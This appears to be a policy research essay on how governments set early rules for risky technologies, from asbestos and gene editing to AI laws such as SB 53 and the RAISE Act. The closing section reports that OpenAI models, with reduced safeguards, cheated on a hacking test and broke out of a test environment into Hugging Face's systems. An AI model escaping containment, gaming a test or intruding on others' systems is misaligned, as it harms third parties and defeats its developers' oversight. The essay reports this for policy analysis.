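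*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reaches an overlapping list by judging each risk on whether people understand it and whether anyone has the power to reduce it. It finds that governments have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, for example when a new engine emits known pollutants. They have also done well with nuclear plants and airlines, where a few competent organisations can build in several layers of safety. Risks from scientific research are easier to control than risks from products on sale, because public funders can attach conditions and researchers form small, close networks. Governments have struggled most when scientists discover a new way for something to cause harm, or when the harm depends on how millions of people choose to use a technology.

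### The Collingridge dilemma

Two of the eight conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is new, little money depends on it, but people often cannot say how it will cause harm. By the time they can, companies and customers have come to rely on it. In 1910 a government could easily have steered the car industry, but nobody foresaw smog. When a chemist in Los Angeles traced smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, Americans had already built their suburbs around the car.

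David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early in a technology's development "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", while later "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

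Technologies can be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they cannot. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of industrial democracies, which put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Regulators lost the early arguments but won later, as the damage grew and engineers showed that controls would work. But the article adds that this counts as success only if nature can tolerate the delay, and there is no second chance after an extinction or a new epidemic.

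Collingridge assumed that many decisions about technology would turn out to be wrong, so he wanted people to favour decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply rather than rely on better forecasting. That meant keeping several technical options open, preferring options with low fixed costs, and distrusting huge projects that take years to build. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power, the space shuttle and prefabricated tower blocks. A country that gets its electricity from many small plants can abandon a bad design, though it gives up economies of scale.

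Genus and Stirling think that people who cite the dilemma often neglect this part of Collingridge's work, which they also find incomplete. He wanted everyone affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to decide who is affected or how they could prevail over large companies. He did see that competition makes decisions harder to correct, because rivals rush to develop one approach and stop exploring others.

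The gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 come close to what he recommended. The NIH could revise them without a vote in Congress, and did so as the evidence came in. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is much harder to change because it is set by statute. In November 2024 the country's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, but only Parliament can make that change.

Being able to revise a rule easily does not help much if the harm it was meant to prevent cannot be undone, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

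### Asbestos

People understood the danger of asbestos long before governments controlled it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government study published in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and more often in those who had worked longest. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only certain factory processes and left out most people who used the finished product, such as builders and the men who insulated ships.

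In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company that employed them tried to stop him from publishing. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, including in people who had only lived near the mines. British imports still kept rising until the 1970s. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

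Asbestos was cheap and fireproof, large companies depended on it, and for many uses the alternatives cost more or worked less well. Its victims were easy to overlook because mesothelioma usually appears thirty years or more after exposure, and they died one at a time, often long after leaving the job. The 1931 rules may have made things worse by letting officials believe they had already dealt with the problem.

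A scandal eventually sped up reform. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for a few months as a teenager. The government soon lowered the exposure limits and required asbestos removal contractors to have a licence, but a full ban took another 17 years.

### How often are early warnings wrong?

In 2001, the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a collection of case histories that included asbestos. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which introduces a second volume, explains that the agency wanted to know whether people could have acted early enough to prevent the harm. The agency asked contributors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time, and it drew twelve lessons from the cases. The harms ranged from hundreds of thousands of mesothelioma deaths to the collapse of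 fisheries, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

But in every case in the 2001 volume, somebody gave a warning, nobody acted and the warning proved right, so the agency had selected its cases by outcome. The editors saw the problem and asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

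In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* covers cases in which a government was said to have regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They checked each one against the conclusions of international scientific panels, or national panels if there were none, or journal articles if there were neither. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected danger and scientists had at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that it was not real.

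Only four of the 88 passed. Hansen and Tickner found that the danger was real in about a third of the cases. Sceptics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but it had damaged high-altitude spruce forests. In another third, including long-term use of mobile phones, they judged the science unsettled. Some of the rest were scares that no government had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism.

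| False alarm | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Decided to have more corn planted, expecting the disease to return |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required labels on the sweetener because of a suspected cancer risk |
| Food irradiation | Was slow to allow a treatment that kills germs in food |

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918. President Ford approved 135 million dollars for vaccine, and 40 million Americans received it before the programme stopped. The epidemic never came, and some people died because of the vaccination campaign. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic,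 the kind of correctable decision Collingridge recommended. Officials rejected the idea because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, partly because of how they chose the cases. Most of the 88 came from a few books and articles, several by critics of regulation who wanted striking examples and did not always check them. Needless rules that nobody attacked would not be among the 88. Four out of 88 is the share of accusations that held up, not the share of precautionary rules that were unnecessary. Measuring the second share would require a list of the rules themselves.

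Their definition also favours precaution. Scientists can seldom be confident that something is harmless, so an unnecessary rule will often be classed as unsettled and stay there. A rule that is far too strict for a real but tiny danger does not count as a false alarm either. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) raised a further objection to it in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that they had classified uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

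The count shows that many famous stories of overreaction turn out to be wrong when somebody checks them, but it doesn't show how often early rules are a mistake. The harm from a mistaken rule depends on how quickly it can be undone. Most of the experiments that the NIH restricted in 1976 were probably safe, but the agency had greatly loosened the restrictions within about six years.

### Gene-edited babies

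Research ought to be the easiest area in which to set rules early, because a funder can refuse to pay for it. In 2012 biologists showed that they could use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but a change to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to every later generation.

In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee and Paul Berg sat on it, forty years after they organised Asilomar together. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The committee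 noted that edited genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country.

The committee could not enforce any of this, and it acknowledged that each nation had authority to regulate within its borders. Many countries already restricted the practice. The same month, Congress used a spending bill to stop the FDA from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos.

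On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had helped produce twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but He's team had also washed his sperm, which can prevent a father from passing on the virus. The edit was meant to protect the girls from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in simpler ways. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the first committee's warning from three years earlier.

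Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, forged an ethics approval and evaded supervision. This let him avoid the funders and the review committee, which might have stopped him. His field was small and well connected, but that did not stop him either. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and at least one had heard about the pregnancy, but none of them made it public.

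Before the scandal, China already had guidelines, issued in 2003 and shaped by scientists' early warning, that prohibited researchers from implanting embryos used in experiments. The guidelines carried no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court convicted He of practising medicine without a licence and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. A new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethics. Two months later, in response to the scandal, China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

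### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 a Dutch and an American research team each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Supporters say such experiments help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents fear an accident or theft, and doubt that such risky methods are needed to gain these benefits. Leading flu researchers voluntarily paused the work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

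The government stepped in after accidents that did not involve the disputed experiments. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories admitted that they had mishandled live anthrax, left vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. ASPR's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a guide from the health department's emergency preparedness office, says that these incidents led the government to reconsider. That October it stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. It required researchers with contracts to stop and asked those with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected.

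Officials expected the review to take 12 months, but the pause lasted until December 2017. The health department then began reviewing individual proposals before funding them. Its reviewers made nonbinding recommendations and had considered only three proposals by 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that no other department set up such a review.

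What the rules covered caused as much trouble as how strict they were. In an NIH-funded project in Wuhan, researchers gave a bat virus the spike proteins, which viruses use to enter cells, of eight other coronaviruses. The altered virus could infect human cells. The NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 review covered this work, and defenders pointed out that the original virus could infect human cells too. People still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals, but the suspicion that it came from a laboratory changed the politics of this research.

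The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than fourteen months. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it dates from 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding of "dangerous" experiments, and creates an independent review body.

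虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, describes seven prohibited types of work. They include making any pathogen spread more easily and recreating extinct ones such as the 1918 flu. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be shut out of new federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Nobody has made such a microbe, so this part of the policy is fully anticipatory.

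The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, said in the article that the policy's wording is so vague that it could prove too loose or too strict. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain suspended.

The funding power also has limits. A consultancy estimated in 2023 that the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens, and the new policy leaves private work to future legislation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the government supervises the rest. *High Risk Research* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the health department does not disclose how many projects involve the more dangerous pathogens.

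### Comparing the cases

The table shows whether each condition held when people tried to set the rule. "Partly" means it held weakly or for only some of those involved. The last three columns show the attempts that fell short.

| Condition | Gene splicing, 1976 | Embryo research, 1990 | CFCs, 1987 | Bombs in orbit, 1967 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Gene editing, 2015 | Virus research, 2014 | Asbestos, 1931 |
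|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choke point | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Few actors who know one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Little money at stake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Affordable substitute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Clear mechanism | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
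| Trusted forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rivals gain from restraint | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recent related scandal | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

These marks are judgements made after the outcomes were known, and eight cases are too few to prove which of the eight conditions matter. The cases can still provide evidence against some simple claims.

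Low financial stakes did not guarantee an early rule for edited babies or altered flu viruses, and the Montreal Protocol was adopted despite high stakes. Britain settled the embryo question even though people disagreed about whether there was any harm, while the mechanism of asbestos disease was clear for decades with little effect on regulation. Substitutes existed both where early rules were adopted and where they were not. They seem to influence how strict a rule can be more than whether anyone adopts it.

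Having a trusted forum comes closest to separating the successes from the failures. Some of that is hindsight, since people tend to trust a forum once it has produced an agreement. But the forums also had different powers. The NIH could withhold grants, Parliament could create crimes, and treaty negotiators could bind their governments, while the 2015 summit could only publish an opinion.

People covered by the successful rules also had a reason to comply. In research, the reason was a choke point, and Parliament strengthened its own by making a voluntary licence compulsory. The treaties had no choke point, but each government gained from its rivals' restraint. Virus research had an incomplete choke point, and its laboratories had no such gain, because one that stops may see a competitor abroad publish first.

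Virus research is the only case with a clear recent scandal in a related field. The accidents of 2014 led to a pause within about three months, but the review that replaced the pause was weak. The ozone, space and laser treaties did not follow such a scandal.

Gene editing is the hardest case to classify because the 2015 norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos failed once but has restrained almost everyone else. He Jiankui's team, whose work produced three children, is the only one known to have broken it. Most scientists who could edit an embryo depend on universities, funders and journals that would punish them for breaking the norm, but He had taken leave from his university and paid for the work himself.

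## What set off the AI rules adopted up to mid-2026?

Governments have gone further on AI than the 2015 summit could go on gene editing. Drafting dates, legislative findings and sponsors' statements show fairly well what prompted each AI rule adopted up to mid-2026. Some rules were based on forecasts of harm that had not happened. Others followed harm to people named in the news, and a few followed a demonstration of what an AI system could do.

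### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, keep records and make human supervision possible. Most of these rules were written in anticipation of harm, though biased software had already treated some job applicants and benefit claimants unfairly.

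The draft of the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem or screen a job applicant. EU governments started adding some in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, they agreed on a short version that left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later. After ChatGPT became a sensation, the European Parliament went much further, voting in June 2023 for separate duties on the companies that make such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young French and German AI companies. Negotiators reached a compromise in December.

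Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act puts models trained with 10^25 computing operations in this group by default, but lets the regulator consider other measures, such as the number of users. ChatGPT led legislators to replace a placeholder on general-purpose models with a chapter, though it did not originate the Act or the idea of covering such models.

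The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In 2026 the EU amended it to postpone most of the high-risk duties, which rested largely on forecasts, from August of that year to December 2027 or later. The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a few months after a scandal in which users of the chatbot Grok produced such images in huge numbers.

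### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its main requirement was that developers take reasonable care to prevent very large models from causing a catastrophe. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the system down before training began. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the rules. Fines for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

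The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener about acting before a disaster, writing, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe."

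His other decisions suggest that evidence of harm still mattered to him. In the 30 days before the veto, he signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI. Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that voluntary commitments were "not enforceable". Wiener had a point, because a bill that covers too few models still protects people better than no bill. But in 2024 the evidence for the dangers Wiener had in mind was mostly argument and early experiments.

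### Steamboats and red flags

The law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* makes a historical case against SB 1047. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety act that year. The act required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and local judges appointed many poorly qualified inspectors. Accidents continued, and Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852 and set up a central inspection service in 1871. The note argues that SB 1047 would have repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving crucial details to its new board.

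The note also compares SB 1047 to the label-focused Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, because the bill would have judged a model by the computing power and money that went into it rather than by what it could do. As a warning against acting too early and too hard, the note cites Britain, where Parliament in 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines of up to fourteen tons, but they also held back the first motor cars until 1896.

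The note is right about the price threshold. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and computing was getting cheaper so quickly that dangerous models could soon have cost less than that. The state could have adjusted the bill's computing threshold but not its price threshold. SB 53, the bill's successor, has no price threshold.

The note's claim that the bill relied on developers to assess and report their own risks is less convincing. According to the committee's analysis, an independent auditor would have checked developers' compliance, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records and asked a court to intervene. No official would have had to approve a model before its release, so the contrast with modern drug approval holds.

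The complaint about missing details also conflicts with the note's own advice that AI rules should be flexible and regularly updated. An agency with broad power to write rules worked for steamboats in 1871, and the proposed board was a modest version of such an agency. The red flag rule is also not a clear example of regulating too early, since members of Parliament were already discussing fatal accidents in 1865.

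The steamboat history also shows how poorly the size of a disaster predicts the response. Congress passed the 1852 act 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people. The *Sultana* disaster killed an estimated 1,700 or more in 1865, but the next major act came six years later.

### Why SB 53 passed

In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how to regulate frontier AI. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly criticised the bill. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. They argued that predictions, simulations and history count as evidence, as well as harm already observed. For example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

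Bommasani and colleagues drew their main historical warning from the internet. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses it exploited. The courts convicted Morris, but policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the internet's underlying structure, and by the time the internet was commercialised the flaws were entrenched. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use "policy window" to mean the period in which a technology is still easy to change, which is closer to Collingridge's dilemma than to Kingdon's use of the term.

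The report also included evidence that was unavailable at the time of the veto, nearly all of it from tests of what models could do. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94 per cent of expert virologists on one test. The Assembly committee cited similar experiments, including a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic viruses within an hour. Nobody had been hurt, but these results came close to the empirical analysis Newsom had asked for.

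SB 53 also asked much less of developers. Its core duty is that the largest developers must write, publish and follow their own safety framework, and that every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The ban on risky releases, the compulsory audits and the board were gone. The committee lists what else the sponsors gave up along the way:

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
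|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general could issue regulations | Only the legislature can, on a state department's advice |

The last row is odd, given that Newsom had called adaptability critical. SB 53 is harder to update than the bill he vetoed.

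The remaining requirements were close to what the big companies already did. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, includes a finding that the major developers had voluntarily adopted such frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently. Senator Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. The law required little change from a company that was keeping its promises, and it bound that company's rivals as well. Anthropic supported it, but several trade associations did not.

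Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' report and to federal inaction, and mentions no victim or accident. The law's sponsor and signer both justified it with a forecast of harm, which also appears in its text. A scandal behind it would therefore be surprising, and none from the months between the two bills fits.

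The bargaining left one serious flaw. Late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the committee's words. If a model escapes its developer's control or someone steals it, the developer must report this only if it leads to death or injury, unless the event also fits another category. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Legislators had acted on a forecast, but the reporting rules they wrote mostly apply after harm has occurred, so they fit poorly with the break-ins that AI companies have disclosed since July 2026.

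### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. An early State Senate print of the bill included yearly independent audits and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Both houses passed a later version in June 2025. According to *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Willkie, this version still prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

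Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed amendments that City & State (2025) describes as a complete rewrite. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform and got the bill moved closer to SB 53, while the sponsors won back some stronger incident-reporting rules. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace the text in 2026.

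The replacement bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, imposes the same core duty as California's law, except that developers must describe their safety practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a supervisory office that developers pay for, and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Its definition of a critical safety incident now matches California's, so it no longer covers a model that acts on its own without hurting anyone.

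In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors justified the Act entirely with forecasts. They warned that it might soon be too late to deal with severe risks, and quoted a similar warning from the California report. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, called the law "New York seeing around the corner". Hail and colleagues found that governments copy one another's rules on corporate fraud, and governments seem to do the same with rules for dangers that nobody has yet experienced.

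Illinois's SB 315 restored part of what the other two states had removed. It has similar publication and reporting duties, and from 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, the month the AI companies' disclosures began. The timing is probably a coincidence, since Bommasani and colleagues had named Illinois a year earlier among the states considering yearly audits.

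### Laws with victims behind them

For years the Dutch tax authority accused parents who claimed childcare benefit of fraud, often over small mistakes, and demanded all the money back. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring program to help choose which claims to check, and the program treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. Thousands of families fell into debt. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the authority must consider whether full repayment was proportionate. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Parliament then passed a law to compensate each wronged parent with at least 30,000 euros.

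Rules for the software itself came more slowly. The Dutch government set up a public register of algorithms, but did not at first require its agencies to use it, and created a unit in the data protection authority to oversee algorithms. Campaigners also cited the affair in Brussels, where the European Parliament secured a clause in the AI Act requiring public bodies to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights before using it. The EU postponed this requirement, among others, in 2026.

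Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not AI in the modern sense. From 2015 the welfare agency's computers spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over every fortnight and demanded repayment if the result did not match what the person had reported. Anyone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could wrongly appear to have underreported their income. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people without a lawful basis, and dropped the method in late 2019 when it faced defeat in court.

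A royal commission reported in July 2023 and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions by government. In 2024 Parliament revived an expert council on administrative decisions, which the commission had also proposed. But the consultation on the framework opened only that November, sixteen months after the report. In both countries the state had done the harm, and it paid for the damage much more readily than it restricted its own use of computers.

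Laws came faster when the wrongdoer was a company or a private person. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243. While it was pending, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

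SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a child, they must remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is a machine, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from the child. People injured by a violation can sue. The deaths helped get SB 243 passed, but on the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

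The federal Take It Down Act also began with a case involving teenagers. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and her friends in Texas, and her family struggled for months to get them removed. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill the following June. Congress passed it almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to take them down after a victim complains.

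At the conference panel Bracy reported on, Gill Whitehead of Oxford spoke of society's "very low tolerance for harm to children", which helps explain why these two laws passed so quickly. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute added that the harm chatbots do to children is often hard to prove because the conversations are private. The harm from fake nude pictures is easier to prove, and Congress has passed a law on them, though it has passed no safety law for frontier developers.

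### Orders that followed a demonstration

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT. The order used a Korean War law on defence production to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. No disaster had occurred, but Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI had given him more to worry about.

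Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had not put the order's duties into law. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023–24, and none that placed safety duties on frontier developers was enacted. SB 53 and the RAISE Act still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

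A second demonstration came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed it could find thousands of weaknesses in software that the internet depends on. Strait told Bracy's panel that this was worrying because serious cyberattacks had always taken money, time and expertise, and models were reducing the need for all three.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing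 in practice. Biden's order, which Trump had scrapped 17 months earlier as too burdensome, had only required companies to report.

### Which rules bind, and which last

| Rule | Main prompt | Main duty | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Forecast, then ChatGPT | Manage risks of high-risk uses and the most capable models | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Forecast | Prevent catastrophe, hold back risky models | Vetoed |
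| SB 53, 2025 | Forecast and test results | Publish and follow own framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Forecast | Same, with faster reporting | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Forecast | Same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |
| Dutch compensation law, 2022 | Harm by the state | Pay the victims | Payments made, few binding rules on software |
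| Response to Robodebt | Harm by the state | Repay unlawful debts | Wider framework still at consultation in late 2024 |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Teenagers' deaths | Protect users at risk of suicide, and children | In force since January 2026 |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Fake nude images of girls | Remove images within 48 hours | In force |
| US executive order, 2023 | ChatGPT | Report large training runs and test results | Revoked after 15 months |
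| US access framework, June 2026 | Mythos | None, as access is voluntary | Still operating in autumn 2026 |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Mythos | Withdraw two models | Lifted after 19 days |

When companies or their users had visibly hurt somebody, legislators told companies what to do, down to the number of hours. American laws based on forecasts of harm mostly let developers choose their own safety measures and require them to publish those measures, though a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The EU is the exception, since its Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce the dangers they find. The Commission was extending a familiar kind of product-safety law, and few of the companies it would restrict were European.

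American legislators have voted for firm duties based on a forecast. The legislatures of California and New York both passed bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but both governors blocked the bans after heavy lobbying. The cost to the industry may explain why the bans failed as much as the lack of victims does. Holding back a finished model could cost billions, far more than having a chatbot remind a child to take a break.

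The rules that followed a demonstration have lasted the shortest time, but mainly because presidents made them by executive order. An order takes effect without a vote in Congress, and the same president or the next one can cancel it just as quickly. If Congress had written the 2023 reporting duty into a statute, Trump could not have revoked it on his first day.

Among the state laws, those passed in response to people being harmed look less likely to be overridden by federal law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the Act soon after Trump issued a December 2025 executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. The order told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, with an exception for laws that protect children but not for laws about catastrophes.

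## What have the AI incidents since July 2026 changed?

The state laws on frontier AI were based on forecasts, and in July 2026 part of what had been forecast happened on a small scale. OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in injured nobody, and the known damage was modest. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out.

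### The disclosures

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters reconstruction cited by Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and told the police, without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's staff noticed clues that weekend. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* adds that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

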